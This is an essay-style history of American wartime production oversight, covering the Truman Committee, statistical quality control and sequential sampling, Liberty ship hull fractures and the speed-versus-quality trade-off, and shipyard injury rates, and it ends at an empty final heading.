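The Truman Committee used its own investigators rather than relying on the Army or the contractors. It started in 1941 with $15,000 and seven senators. After it cut the cost of Army camps, its budget rose to $50,000 by that autumn, according to the Levin Center, and Fandom's *Truman Committee* puts it at $360,000 three years later. The money paid for staff who could fly to Pittsburgh the same day. The committee could also subpoena witnesses and documents, so a company could not end an inquiry by refusing to cooperate.

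The committee needed those investigators to check tips, which varied widely in quality. Rohan (1944), writing from Racine, Wisconsin, urged Truman to look into dangerous tugboats before starting on a batch of useless hand grenades, and suggested that more men might have drowned in the invasion than been shot. At Lockland, the committee's staff first made a preliminary inquiry, and the committee held hearings only after they found good grounds for the complaints.

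Witnesses could speak without their employers in the room. The senators heard Lockland inspectors in closed session. According to a Truman Committee press release (1943), they also spoke privately with about 250 people in a dispute over wasted labor at an aircraft plant in Dallas. Even so, Greulich and other officers tried to intimidate the Lockland witnesses during the investigation. The committee responded by naming Greulich in its public report, which made retaliation riskier for other officers.

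Publishing reports also gave the committee influence, though it could not prosecute anyone or stop a production line. The Army had found nothing wrong at Lockland when the committee asked privately, but it lowered the plant's rating within weeks of the hearings. The committee used publicity with some restraint. Truman said it had toned down the Lockland report to avoid alarming the public, and the report called Curtiss-Wright's overall performance "creditable."

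Truman had studied a Civil War committee of Congress that interfered with the conduct of the war, and he kept his own committee out of military strategy. This gave generals less reason to shut it out and made it harder to abolish, as some in Congress and the White House wanted to do after Pearl Harbor. It still judged equipment, and in the same July report it criticized the Army for building so many P-40 fighters when the better P-51 was available.

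### What the committee could not see

The committee mostly learned of problems from people willing to report them. The charges against the three officers covered the year up to 30 March 1943, so inspection at Lockland had probably been failing for many months before the letters arrived. A plant where every inspector was afraid or had been bribed might have produced no letters. The committee also chose not to pursue some complaints. Critics accused it of avoiding the charge by the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People that military contractors discriminated in hiring.

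The Truman Committee pressed contractors for output as well as quality. In February 1943, a month after receiving the Lockland complaints, Truman announced an investigation of Ford's Willow Run bomber plant and a Curtiss-Wright aircraft plant because there was "virtually no production at either," according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *U.S. Plane Production* (1943). A manager reading this news could reasonably have concluded that senators were more likely to punish a factory for slow production than for careless work.

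The committee had to rely on the armed services for information on how weapons performed. In August 1944 an Air Forces technical officer advised that reports on Lockland's engines were routine and of no interest to the senators. The committee received them only because the office that handled relations with Congress insisted. In 1942 the Army had answered criticism of its aircraft with combat figures so secret that, TIME reported, officials tore them up before the senators left the room. The senators therefore could not take the numbers away and check them. The War Department kept the atomic bomb project almost entirely from Congress.

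## How can a factory be checked without slowing it down?

When the Army tightened its checks at Lockland, production fell. Most factories face a milder version of this problem, because inspection takes time and unchecked items may be defective. American war industry adopted statistical quality control on a large scale after 1940 to ease this conflict between speed and quality. The method uses probability theory to calculate how few items an inspector can test and still estimate the quality of the rest within stated odds.

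Testing every item has limits. According to *AMCP 706 248*, an Army handbook on ordnance quality, people who inspect large lots get tired and miss defects. The contractor also starts relying on the government's inspectors to find bad items and neglects its own inspection. Some tests, such as firing a shell, destroy the item, so they can't be run on every one.

### Control charts

Walter Shewhart, a physicist, began studying inspection data from a Western Electric telephone factory in 1924. According to *Introduction Historical Background*, the opening chapter of a quality control textbook, he started from the fact that no machine makes exactly the same thing twice. Much of the variation comes from small causes that are always present. The rest has a particular cause, such as a worn tool or a poor batch of steel, which somebody can find and remove. A control chart helps workers tell the two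 kinds of variation apart while the machine is still running.

Suppose 2 percent of the fuzes from a machine are defective when it runs normally, and an inspector tests 200 an hour. The inspector should find about four defective fuzes each hour. The standard deviation of the defective share is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 200), or about 0.01, which is two fuzes. The usual rule sets the upper limit three standard deviations above the average, which is about 5 percent, or ten fuzes. A machine running normally will reach that limit in fewer than one sample in a hundred, so an inspector who finds ten defective fuzes has good reason to stop it. Six are probably due to chance, and stopping the machine for them would waste production time.

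A control chart saves time only if test results come back quickly. The Army's cloth-testing laboratory in Philadelphia drew charts for its wartime suppliers, but Backer admitted in *Use of Acceptance Testing Data to Substantiate Specification Requirements* that they had not prevented defects as intended. By the time a result was ready, the mill had often changed its materials. The laboratory also took five strength readings from a single piece of cloth. These varied less than readings from five separate pieces would have, so the limits were too narrow and few mills appeared to be under control.

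The laboratory could still use the charts to persuade mills. It showed them how they compared with their competitors, which were identified by code letters, and some mills corrected their methods without any penalty.

### Accepting a lot from a sample

A buyer who can't watch the machines can still check what arrives by acceptance sampling, which means testing a random sample from a lot to decide whether to accept all of it. The chance of rejecting a good lot is called the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one is called the consumer's risk. ASQ, the American Society for Quality, credits Harold Dodge and colleagues at Bell Laboratories with developing these terms.

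Suppose the buyer is content with lots that are 1 percent defective but wants to keep out lots that are 5 percent defective. An inspector tests 132 items from a large lot and accepts the lot if at most 3 are defective. If a share p of the lot is defective, the chance of acceptance is

P(accept) = Σ C(132, k) p<sup>k</sup> (1 − p)<sup>132 − k</sup>, summed over k = 0, 1, 2 and 3,

where C(132, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 132 items are the bad ones. At p = 0.01 the sum is about 0.96, so the producer's risk is about 4 percent. At p = 0.05 it is about 0.10, which is the consumer's risk. Lots between these two levels get less consistent treatment: one with 2 percent defects passes about 73 percent of the time and one with 3 percent about 44 percent.

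These odds depend almost entirely on the number of items tested, and hardly at all on the fraction of the lot they make up. *The Adjustment of Lot Sizes of Ammunition and Ammunition Components* (Reed and Simon, 1941) pointed out that many Army specifications nevertheless required a sample proportional to the lot, which gave bad manufacturers a reason to submit small lots. Suppose the rule is to test 1 percent of a lot and reject it if anything fails. If 5 percent of the items are defective, a lot of 10,000 has less than a 1 percent chance of passing, while a lot of 1,000 has a 60 percent chance.

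Reed and Simon, both Army Ordnance officers, were trying to speed up production. Small lots of ammunition were delaying manufacturers and crowding the proving ground where the Army test-fired samples. They proposed combining successive lots of a component, such as primers, when engineering evidence and test results showed that the lots were essentially alike. The average lot of finished rounds would grow from about 6,000 to 18,000, but the sample from each lot would only double, so the Army would fire a third fewer test rounds for the same output.

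They proposed more caution when a manufacturer was new or had lost control of its process. Its first lot would be only about 2,500 rounds, with 50 tested. They tied easier treatment to current test results, a safeguard that Lockland's "A" rating lacked.

### Wald's sequential test

If the first 20 items in a 132-item test include five bad ones, testing the rest is wasteful. An officer made a similar complaint about weapons tests to W. Allen Wallis, who directed Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, a wartime team of statisticians working for the government. According to Wallis's 1980 account, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), some tests required thousands of rounds, though an experienced observer could often judge the result after a few hundred. The officer wanted a mechanical rule for stopping early.

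Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman made some progress, then took the problem to Abraham Wald, a stronger mathematician. Wald thought such tests might exist but would be less powerful than the standard ones. Two days later he called to say they were more powerful, and that he knew how to construct them. The encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* describes a forerunner from 1929, in which Dodge and his colleague Harry Romig took a second sample only when the first was inconclusive.

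Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out the general theory. After each item, the inspector compares how likely the results so far would be if the lot were bad with how likely they would be if it were good. Call the good and bad defect rates p<sub>0</sub> and p<sub>1</sub>, the producer's risk α and the consumer's risk β. After n items, of which d are defective, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

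(p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>0</sub>)<sup>d</sup> × [(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>n − d</sup>.

The inspector rejects the lot when this ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, accepts it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise tests another item. With defect rates of 1 and 5 percent, an α of 5 percent and a β of 10 percent, each bad item multiplies the ratio by 5 and each good one by about 0.96. The inspector rejects the lot at 18 and accepts it at about 0.105.

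Nobody on a factory floor has to calculate this. Taking logarithms turns the two limits into parallel straight lines on a graph of defective items against items tested. If G = ln(p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>0</sub>) + ln[(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)/(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)], which is about 1.651 here, the lines are

- reject if d ≥ ln[(1 − β)/α]/G + sn, which is 1.751 + 0.02499n
- accept if d ≤ −ln[(1 − α)/β]/G + sn, which is −1.364 + 0.02499n

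where the slope s is ln[(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)/(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)]/G. An inspector can work from a short table:

| Defective items so far | Accept once this many items have been tested | Reject if the latest defective item came no later than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | – |
| 1 | 95 | – |
| 2 | 135 | item 9 |
| 3 | 175 | item 49 |

The average number of items tested is approximately

[P(accept) × ln(β/(1 − α)) + P(reject) × ln((1 − β)/α)] / [p ln(p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>0</sub>) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − p<sub>0</sub>))].

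The sequential plan requires inspecting about 81 items on average if 1 percent of the lot is defective (−1.994/−0.0247), and about 58 if 5 percent is defective (2.376/0.0413). The fixed plan has similar risks and requires 132.

The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of Wald's test on bad lots, because an inspector using the fixed plan can also stop at the fourth defective item. On a lot with 5 percent defects, that happens after about 77 items on average. Wald's test saves more on good lots, and this matters more to a program in a hurry because those are the lots it wants to ship. Lots of middling quality take the longest under Wald's test, up to about 98 items on average. An unlucky run can go well past 132, so inspectors often set an upper limit.

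In late 1944, cloth deliveries exceeded what the Philadelphia laboratory could test. The Army had the mills test their own lots, using larger samples and a sequential sampling plan, and accepted or rejected each lot based on the mill's results. The laboratory tested samples at planned intervals, and inspectors compared its results with the mill's. This avoided the bottleneck but made the mills the main testers, so the independent check depended on how often the government repeated the tests and what it did when the results differed.

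### How the methods reached the factories

Bell engineers had sampling tables by 1927, but by 1937 only about a dozen mass-production industries routinely used statistical quality control. Most engineers thought their own factory was a special case, and few statisticians knew the methods. The Army's Picatinny Arsenal was an early user, sampling ammunition by 1934 under Leslie Simon, who later co-wrote the report on lot sizes.

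In December 1940 the War Department asked the American Standards Association for standards on the subject. According to Hunter's *Application of Statistical Methods in 1940*, the drafting committee included Dodge, Simon and W. Edwards Deming, a statistician at the Census Bureau. The committee used an emergency procedure but still sent drafts out for criticism, and the association approved the first two American War Standards on 27 May 1941. A third followed in 1942. The three standards explained how to make control charts and use them during production.

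Dodge and Romig finished a set of sampling tables for Army Ordnance in 1942. The tables assumed that a supplier would send a continuing series of lots. If the supplier's quality fell below an agreed level, inspection automatically became stricter, without an inspector having to argue for it, and the supplier paid for the returned lots. A supplier could therefore save money by improving its process.

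The training courses began early in 1942, when Wallis, then at Stanford, wrote to the government on behalf of several statisticians to offer help. Deming replied by proposing a short course for engineers. Stanford taught it that year to people from war industries and military purchasing agencies, and the War Production Board then built a national program around the idea. Local colleges supplied the teachers, federal training money paid for the classes, and thousands of inspectors, foremen and engineers attended. Many then trained others in their own plants. The Board also ran courses for executives and sent advisers to firms with particular problems.

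### Did the methods improve quality?

The methods probably helped, but the evidence is weak. *Introduction Historical Background* calls them instrumental in wartime production and mentions that military aircraft output rose from 6,000 in 1940 to 85,000 in 1943. That increase shows little about quality control, because the government had also paid for enormous new factories, and the count includes aircraft that were not fit to fly, such as some of the first B-29s.

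Most of the favorable judgments come from people who had developed or promoted the methods. In *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, Dodge and Romig (1941) credited their own tables with important savings at Bell. Wallis, who helped start the courses, called them a major contribution to the war effort. The War Production Board published its own series of reports on quality control. One was a study of a single company, *Statistical quality control at Lockheed* (Crawford and Hammer, 1945). Another was *Organizations concerned with statistical quality control* (Working and Olds, 1945), whose first author, a statistician, had helped develop the Stanford course.

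These people knew the work well and may have been right. But a firm that volunteers for a course may already be better managed than its neighbors, and wartime plants usually improved with practice anyway. A convincing study would have compared defect rates in similar plants before and after some of them adopted the methods. The mathematical case for Wald's test is much stronger, because with proper sampling it needs fewer items for the same risks.

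### What sampling takes for granted

The probabilities hold only if every item has the same chance of selection. A supplier who chooses the sample can choose good items. A supplier can also resubmit a rejected lot unchanged. If a lot has a 10 percent chance of passing each time, it has a better than even chance of passing at least once in seven attempts, so the buyer has to mark and track rejected lots.

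The records must also be accurate, unlike those in the plants that falsified test results. Statistics can sometimes help identify suspect records. Army poplin had to have at least 106 lengthwise threads per inch, and Backer found many recorded counts of exactly 106 but few of 105 or 104. This could mean that the mills controlled their looms very precisely or that inspectors hesitated to reject a lot for one missing thread.

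Sampling also works only if the test can detect the defect and the defect is common enough to appear in the sample. If one shell in 1,000 will explode in the gun, a random sample of 132 has an 88 percent chance of containing none. An inspector would have to test about 3,000 shells for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A vaccine maker faces the same problem when testing a lot for rare traces of live virus. For dangers like these, a plan that allows three failures is useless, and a sample with no failures is only weak evidence that the lot is safe.

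Each lot should also come from one stable process. Suppose one shift makes 5,000 items with no defects, and another makes 1,000 with 6 percent defective. The combined lot is 1 percent defective and will usually pass, but soldiers who receive the second shift's boxes will find 6 percent of the items defective. Reed and Simon therefore wanted inspectors to take samples in order of production to see where quality had changed. They also refused to combine gunpowder lots, which varied too much.

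Even when all these conditions hold, somebody has to act on the result. Some cloth that failed in Philadelphia went back to the mill, but contracting officers accepted other failed lots at a reduced price or with only a warning, depending partly on how urgently the Army needed the material. Accepting slightly weak cloth may have been sensible, since a soldier is better off with an imperfect uniform than with none, but it meant that the plan's stated risks no longer described what the Army was accepting.

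The laboratory handled a different shortcut more carefully. It had promised results within 24 hours, which left no time to condition cloth at standard humidity for the usual four to six hours. Testing in drier air generally made the cloth seem lighter and weaker than it was. When a result was in doubt, the staff conditioned the cloth as usual and tested it again. This saved time on most samples, and errors from the dry air were more likely to delay good cloth than to let weak cloth through.

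### Why did many firms stop using the methods?

After the war, American factories could sell almost anything they made, because Europe's industry was in ruins and customers at home had waited years for new goods. Managers therefore saw little reason to pay for better quality. Many of the women who had worked in inspection departments left, and the veterans who replaced them had not taken the courses.

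Deming mostly blamed management. In *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (1971), he wrote that sending someone on an eight-day course was "too often the end, not the beginning" of a quality program. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), he also faulted his fellow statisticians for failing to explain to American managers what the methods could do. The wartime program had offered courses for executives, but a manager who adopted the methods mainly to satisfy a military customer could drop them when the contract ended.

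The methods did not disappear after the war. Seventeen local groups that had formed during the war joined together in 1946 to create the American Society for Quality Control. When the society asked industrial organizations in 1956 to approve the wartime standards, all but three did so at once, and the other three agreed later. This shows that quality specialists still respected the methods, but it does not show how many factories used them.

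Acceptance sampling lasted longest where a powerful buyer required it. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) traces the later military tables back to the wartime plans, and the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963) was mandatory for all the armed services. The department's weapons testing had also inspired Wald's sequential test, but Medlin, Dennis and colleagues found that recent defense testing had made too little use of sequential methods, which could save a lot of money and time.

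## Did building ships faster make them weaker?

Sixteen American shipyards built the 2,699 Liberty ships, the largest production run of any single ship design. The design was based on a simple British cargo steamer. According to Bourneuf's *Workhorse of the Fleet* (1990), a British mission brought the steamer's plans to New York in the autumn of 1940 because German submarines were sinking ships faster than British yards could replace them. American yards built their version using new methods, and some of the hulls cracked.

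### How the yards built a ship in weeks

In a traditional shipyard, workers riveted a hull together piece by piece on the slipway, and the yard could not start another ship there until it had launched the first. The Liberty yards did most of the assembly elsewhere, in sections weighing up to 45 tons that cranes then lifted onto the slipway. Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3* (2021), a post on a naval history blog, estimates that about 80 percent of a ship's steel was already in these sections when the yard laid the keel.

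The yards also welded plates together instead of overlapping and riveting them. Welding was faster, made the hull lighter, and was easier to teach to people who had never built a ship. Each Liberty ship had almost 600,000 feet of welded joints, or more than 110 miles.

*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997), a working paper by an economist, gives figures for the California Shipbuilding Corporation (Calship) in Los Angeles. Calship's first Liberty ship, delivered in February 1942, took 273 days and 1.73 million hours of labor, while its last, delivered in May 1944, took 48 days and 475,000 hours. A yard in Richmond, California, finished one ship in about a week as a publicity stunt.

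Welding whole ships was itself a risk. A Navy board later investigated the cracks, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings of the Merchant Marine Council* (1944) reprinted its interim report. Until about 1936, the board wrote, American yards had welded almost no merchant vessels except small ships and barges, and large welded ships were still uncommon when the war began. The Navy had adopted welding more slowly, starting with minor parts of a ship before moving to major ones, and had no disastrous failures. In 1944, its large warships still had riveted joints in carefully chosen places. The new merchant yards could not easily do the same, because they had saved time and money by buying little riveting equipment.

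### Why the hulls cracked

A ship in waves bends like a beam. When a crest lifts the middle of the hull, the bow and stern droop and the deck stretches. Heavy tanks at both ends of an otherwise empty ship bend it in a similar way, even in still water. But the average stress from this bending was too low to break a sound hull. In the tanker *Schenectady*, which broke in calm water, engineers calculated a deck stress of 10,700 pounds per square inch, about a third of what ordinary ship steel can carry before it stretches permanently.

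Stress is much higher than average at a sharp corner or a flaw, because the load has to pass around the gap. Engineers call these places notches. The Liberty ship's cargo hatches were large openings in the deck, with notches at their square corners. Slag or gas bubbles inside a weld create smaller notches.

Warm steel usually stretches a little at a notch, which spreads the load over the surrounding metal. Some steel loses this ability in the cold and cracks instead. The tip of the crack is a new, sharper notch, so the crack keeps spreading. Steel that behaves this way is called notch sensitive.

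In a riveted hull, a crack that reaches the edge of a plate often stops there, because the next plate is a separate piece of metal. Welding joins the plates into one continuous sheet, so a crack can cross the deck and run down both sides of the ship in moments.

The *Schenectady* broke on the night of 16 January 1943, in below-freezing air, at a dock in Portland, Oregon, soon after its sea trials. The deck and sides split just behind the bridge with a noise heard a mile away, and only the bottom plates held. The middle of the ship rose out of the water while the bow and stern settled on the riverbed. The Coast Guard blamed defective welds in critical seams. According to TWI, a British welding institute, the steel was of a quality known to be acceptable for riveted ships.

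Another tanker, the *Esso Manhattan*, broke in two off New York that March. The crack began in a weld that contained slag and pores. The steel met existing standards, but later tests showed that much of it was sensitive to notches and cold. In January 1944, the Liberty ship *Samuel Dexter* cracked at the corners of two hatches in the North Atlantic. The cracks opened and closed by an inch as the ship moved in the swell. After three days, with bad weather forecast, the crew abandoned ship.

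The mills' usual strength test did not measure notch sensitivity. The federal Ship Structure Committee wrote that nobody had recognized this property as important when the yards bought their wartime steel. Its letter accompanied Williams and Meyerson's *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan* (1949), a government report on a later break. The Irvin Works had faked some of its steel tests, but brittle plates would have passed properly conducted tests too.

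*US built merchant ship structural failures* (Sinclair, 2008), an online summary of a history by Peter Elphick, credits metallurgists under Constance Tipper at Cambridge with explaining the cracking. American ship steel had less manganese relative to its carbon than British steel, and was more likely to turn brittle. This would explain why welded ships built in Britain cracked less often.

### What the Navy's board found

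The Secretary of the Navy appointed the board in April 1943, after the two tankers broke. Its conclusions, dated 15 July 1946, appeared in the U.S. Navy's *Final report of a Board of investigation* (1947). The board examined the records of 4,694 welded merchant ships and found that 970 had suffered fractures. In 25 of them, a crack had gone right through the main deck or the bottom. Eight ships were lost and 26 people died. The lecture notes *WWII Welded Merchant Vessel Structural Failures (Fleet-Wide)* add that four of the eight broke in two and crews abandoned the other four.

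These totals include tankers and other types. Among Liberty ships, Thompson counted 103 that had at least one class I fracture by June 1946, a crack that sank the ship or put it in danger. Another 291 had a class II fracture, a crack that could become dangerous but was not immediately so. Together these ships made up about 15 percent of the Liberty fleet.

The board blamed the fractures on a combination of notches and steel that was notch sensitive at the temperatures where the ships sailed. *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (Cushing, 2016) quotes the board's finding that the existing specifications could not exclude such steel. Bad design and bad welding both create notches, and the board tried to divide the blame between them. UNC Charlotte's engineering case study *Liberty Ship Fatigue Failures* reports that the board attributed 25 percent of 2,504 fractures to poor workmanship,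 20 percent to a mixture of workmanship and design, and the remaining 55 percent to design so poor that perfect work would have made little difference.

The board was not independent. Its four members came from the Coast Guard, the Navy, the Maritime Commission and the American Bureau of Shipping. The Commission had ordered the ships, and the Bureau had certified the hulls and accepted that large welded hulls were safe enough. The board therefore had an obvious reason to blame careless welders, but it put more of the blame on the design, which makes that finding more believable.

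The welders' work was often poor, however. The interim report criticized the yards for their "general disregard," early in the war, of planned welding procedures that slowed production. It also found far too few competent supervisors and inspectors. Some yards paid bonuses for fast work. In Baltimore, prosecutors accused nine welders of "slugging," or laying pieces of metal in a joint and covering them with a thin weld. One was the young man whose eighteen-month sentence critics compared with Anaconda's suspended one. At Calship, some unskilled welders had skilled friends take their qualifying tests.

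Not every shortcut had the effect engineers feared. A weld shrinks as it cools and pulls on the steel around it, so a bad welding sequence can leave stress locked in the hull. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings of the Merchant Marine Council* (1945) reported that researchers working for the board had concluded that this stress did not contribute materially to the ships breaking, though many experts had first suspected it. Careful welding sequences did, however, reduce cracking in ships still on the slipway.

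### Thompson's estimate of the trade-off

Thompson wanted to know whether the yards became more productive through experience, as economists had long believed. Earlier studies had assumed that every Liberty ship was equally good. Thompson found records in the National Archives of the labor hours, building dates, fractures and war damage for each ship Calship built. By February 1946, 63 of Calship's 306 standard Liberty ships had fractured, 19 of them with class I fractures.

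Thompson measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop a serious fracture, and estimated that probability with a probit model. This is a statistical method for outcomes that either happen or don't:

P(fracture) = Φ(1.25 − 5.18L + 0.46S − 0.70D − 0.18T)

Here L is direct labor in millions of hours, and S is years of war service. D is 1 if the yard laid the keel in May 1943 or later, after a redesign, and 0 otherwise. T is the time from the yard's first keel laying to this ship's, in hundreds of days. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution function, turns the sum into a probability.

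A ship begun in mid-January 1943 (T = 6) that served for two and a half years would have about a 10 percent chance of a fracture if it took 500,000 hours of direct labor (a sum of −1.27), and about a 31 percent chance if it took 350,000 hours (a sum of −0.49). With the redesign, the chance for the 350,000-hour ship falls to about 12 percent. By this estimate, the redesign reduced the risk as much as another 135,000 hours of labor would have (0.70 ÷ 5.18 = 0.135 million).

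The link between labor and cracks is unlikely to be due to chance. It remained when Thompson changed the form of the model and accounted for the order in which the yard built the ships. The size of the link is much less certain. The standard error on the labor figure is 1.8, so the true value could plausibly be from about 1.7 to 8.7.

Thompson then estimated how much of the yard's progress came from lower quality by converting fractures into hours of labor. Thompson assumed that a class I fracture took a ship out of service for two months and required 150,000 hours of repairs, and that a class II fracture took it out for one month and required 50,000 hours. With Calship's mix of the two, each fractured ship added roughly 100,000 hours of labor. If a third of ships fractured, the average was about 33,000 hours per ship built, while the yard had cut the labor in each ship by more than 1.2 million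 hours.

Lower quality therefore explains very little of the productivity gain. The loss in quality was equivalent to at most 3 percent of the labor the first ship needed, and it fell to less than 0.5 percent of the gain after the redesign. New equipment mattered far more. Thompson attributes a 45 percent fall in hours over the first twenty ships to the completion of the yard, which was still being built when work on them began. Later investment, such as larger cranes and more welding machines, accounts for a 70 percent reduction, partly offset by a 30 percent increase as the yard took on more workers. On average, about 5 percent of the fall in hours remains unexplained.

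The 1997 paper concluded that this left no room for learning from experience. In the more cautious version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Thompson (2001) writes that estimates of learning are sensitive to the new data on capital, and that part of the productivity gain came with a loss of quality.

The risk to a crew could be large even if the amount of labor involved was small. For ships begun before May 1943, the model's estimated chance of a fracture rises from almost zero to nearly a third as direct labor falls from 1.25 million hours to 350,000.

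### Was it haste or something else?

Thompson's model doesn't separate the reasons a ship took fewer hours to build. A new crane that saved 50,000 hours looks the same in the data as a crew of welders who skimped on 50,000 hours of work. Some new equipment both saved labor and made ships weaker. Late in 1942, yards began to use more automatic welding machines, which weakened some critical joints even if nobody hurried.

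The model also leaves out steel quality and weather, and all its data come from one yard. If the plates Calship received in late 1942 were more brittle than earlier ones, or if its later ships sailed in colder seas, either effect could appear in the model as an effect of labor. Adjusting for date removes a steady trend but not a sudden change. The estimated benefit of the redesign could likewise include the effect of closer supervision of welders, which yards also began after the *Schenectady* broke.

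Evidence from another yard suggests that design mattered more than careful welding. Bethlehem-Fairfield in Baltimore had serious problems with its welders, some of whom tried to use two welding rods in machines designed for one. But the yard riveted some seams, and according to Sinclair its ships cracked much less often than others. Some people suspected that Bethlehem, which also made steel, was sending its best plates to its own yard, so the rivets may not fully explain the difference. Sinclair also reports that slugged welds did at least as well as correct ones in tests. This result is surprising and comes only from a summary of a book, so it is weak evidence that slugging was harmless. Welding clearly mattered more among T2 tankers, the *Schenectady*'s type. According to TWI, half of their fractures began in welds away from any design flaw.

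Haste and weak design could both contribute to the same fracture. A hull usually broke only when a notch, brittle steel and a heavy load were all present, so removing any one of them could have saved it. Calship built its ships to the same plans, so Thompson's comparison shows how much fast work worsened an already weak design. With rounded hatch corners and better steel, the same hurried welding would probably have done less damage.

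Speed also affected the choice of design. A slower program would have built a few large welded ships, sailed them through several winters and corrected the plans. The Maritime Commission had hundreds of ships under construction before anyone knew how the first ones would behave in the cold, so it repeated each mistake many times, as the Army did with the B-29.

### Was a ship that might crack worth building?

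In the first four months of the war, German forces sank more than 215 merchant ships. According to Naval Gazing, new construction did not permanently overtake losses until December 1942. Before then, a cargo ship with a weak hull was much more useful than a better one that arrived six months later.

Thompson's assumptions allow a rough estimate of how much delay would have been worth accepting to prevent the cracks. If each of the 103 Liberty ships with class I fractures lost two months and each of the 291 others lost one, the fleet lost about 500 months of service, or 41 years. If the 2,580 standard Liberty ships averaged two and a half years of service, as Calship's did, they would have served about 6,450 years in all. The fleet lost well under 1 percent of its service to cracks, and perhaps close to 1 percent after adding repeated fractures and lost ships. A precaution that slowed the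 whole program by much more than 1 percent would have lost more shipping than it saved.

The death tolls support the same conclusion. Structural failures killed 26 people over the whole period the board examined. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Coast Guard At War, Volume XIII* (1944) lists 271 American merchant seamen reported killed in action and 2,447 reported missing in the year to June 1943 alone. Luck kept the toll from structural failures down, though. The *Schenectady* broke at a dock, and a Coast Guard ship was close enough to rescue the crew of the *Esso Manhattan*.

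This is a strong argument for building the ships, but it does not justify every weakness in them. It also became somewhat less persuasive after December 1942, just before the *Schenectady* broke. And it assumes that a safer ship would have taken longer to build. Careful welding did take longer, but rounding the hatch corners would hardly have slowed construction.

### The American Bureau of Shipping and the repairs

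The American Bureau of Shipping usually checked a ship's structural plans before the Coast Guard did, though the Coast Guard had the final authority. In early 1942 the Bureau told its inspectors and the yards in a letter that finishing serviceable ships early was "of greater national importance than the high measure of perfection" needed for full durability. Maritime Commission officials discussed the letter and did not object.

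Thompson interprets this as an instruction to put speed before safety. That is a little harsh, since the letter still called for serviceable ships and gave up only some of their durability. The trade-off was reasonable for ships that, according to Bourneuf, nobody expected to be useful after the war, though many carried cargo for more than ten years afterward. But the letter also made it easier to pass rough welds, and an inspector could not know whether a rough weld would merely shorten the ship's life or start a crack that broke it in half.

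The yards kept building while the investigation went on. Between February and April 1943, officials ordered important design changes, and they ordered more in early 1944. Builders rounded the hatch corners and strengthened the deck around them. They also restored some of the barriers to cracks that welding had removed. In one method, workers cut four long slots in the deck and covered each with a riveted strap, so that a crack running across the ship would stop at the slot. Crews received new ballast instructions to reduce bending when ships sailed without cargo.

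Changing ships already in service took longer, because each had to go to a repair yard when the military needed it at sea. Workers eventually added the straps to about 1,000 finished Liberty ships, according to Sinclair. Many ships went through a second winter without them, and class I fractures peaked at 20 in January 1944. UNC Charlotte reports that no ship with the crack-stopping devices failed.

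Shipyards could still build new ships quickly after the redesign. Calship laid the keel of its fastest Liberty ship at the end of May 1943 and delivered it 31 days later.

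## How well were workers protected in wartime plants and shipyards?

American shipyards employed 168,000 people in June 1940 and 1.72 million in December 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards*. The yards trained many of them in a hurry, and the haste that left some hulls liable to crack could also injure workers. The Bureau, part of the Labor Department, collected accident reports from tens of thousands of workplaces, so the record of injuries is much fuller than the record of defective parts, though the reports mostly cover harm that appeared immediately.

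### Injury rates during the war

The Bureau's main measure was the injury-frequency rate, the number of disabling injuries per million hours worked. Under the definition that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1952) later printed, an injury is disabling if it kills the worker, causes permanent damage, or leaves the worker unable to do any regular job open to them on at least one later day. A factory employee worked about 2,300 hours in 1943, so a rate of 20 means that between four and five workers in every hundred had a disabling injury that year.

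The rates below come from Kossoris's *Work Injuries in the United States During 1943* (1944) and *Work Injuries in the United States During 1944* (1945).

| Disabling injuries per million hours | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing | 19.9 | 20.0 | 18.4 |
| Shipbuilding | 33.1 | 31.5 | 23.6 |
| Explosives | – | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Work accidents in all industries, including farming and railroads, killed about 18,400 Americans in 1943 and 15,900 in 1944. More than half of the decline came from a sharp cut in construction.

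### More hours or more dangerous hours?

Injuries in manufacturing rose 26 percent between 1942 and 1943, but the rate per hour worked rose only half a percent. Almost all of the increase came from extra hours. The rate had climbed in 1941 and 1942, so the early build-up made factory work more dangerous per hour, but the rate had leveled off by 1943.

The effect of new workers is harder to isolate because these rates do not separate beginners from experienced workers. The shipyard workforce grew two and a half times during 1942 and by about a fifth during 1943, then shrank in 1944. The injury rate barely changed in 1943 and fell by a quarter in 1944. If inexperience had been the main cause of injuries, the rate should have dropped noticeably in 1943, when workforce growth slowed. High turnover may explain the delay, since yards had to keep training beginners to replace people who left.

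Kossoris credited most of the 1944 improvement to the Maritime Commission's accident-prevention work. The navy yards offer a rough comparison, because the Navy ran them itself and the program was for private contractors. From 1943 to the first ten months of 1944, the rate fell 25 percent in yards with Commission contracts, 21 percent in private yards with Navy contracts, and 13 percent in the navy yards. If the navy yards show what would have happened without the program, it accounts for perhaps half of the fall. The share could be higher, since the navy yards were already much safer and had less room to improve.

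The navy yards' injury rate in 1943 was 15.2, against 31.2 in private yards. Slower growth probably explains part of the gap. The navy yards' workforce had grown about sixfold since January 1940, and the private yards' almost eighteenfold. But rates also varied among private yards working for the Navy, from 20.7 in the Ninth Naval District, on the Great Lakes, to 64.3 in the First, in New England. These yards built different kinds of ships, which matters, but a threefold gap among contractors with the same customer suggests that much of the danger depended on how each yard was managed.

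### Were explosives plants really safer than shipyards?

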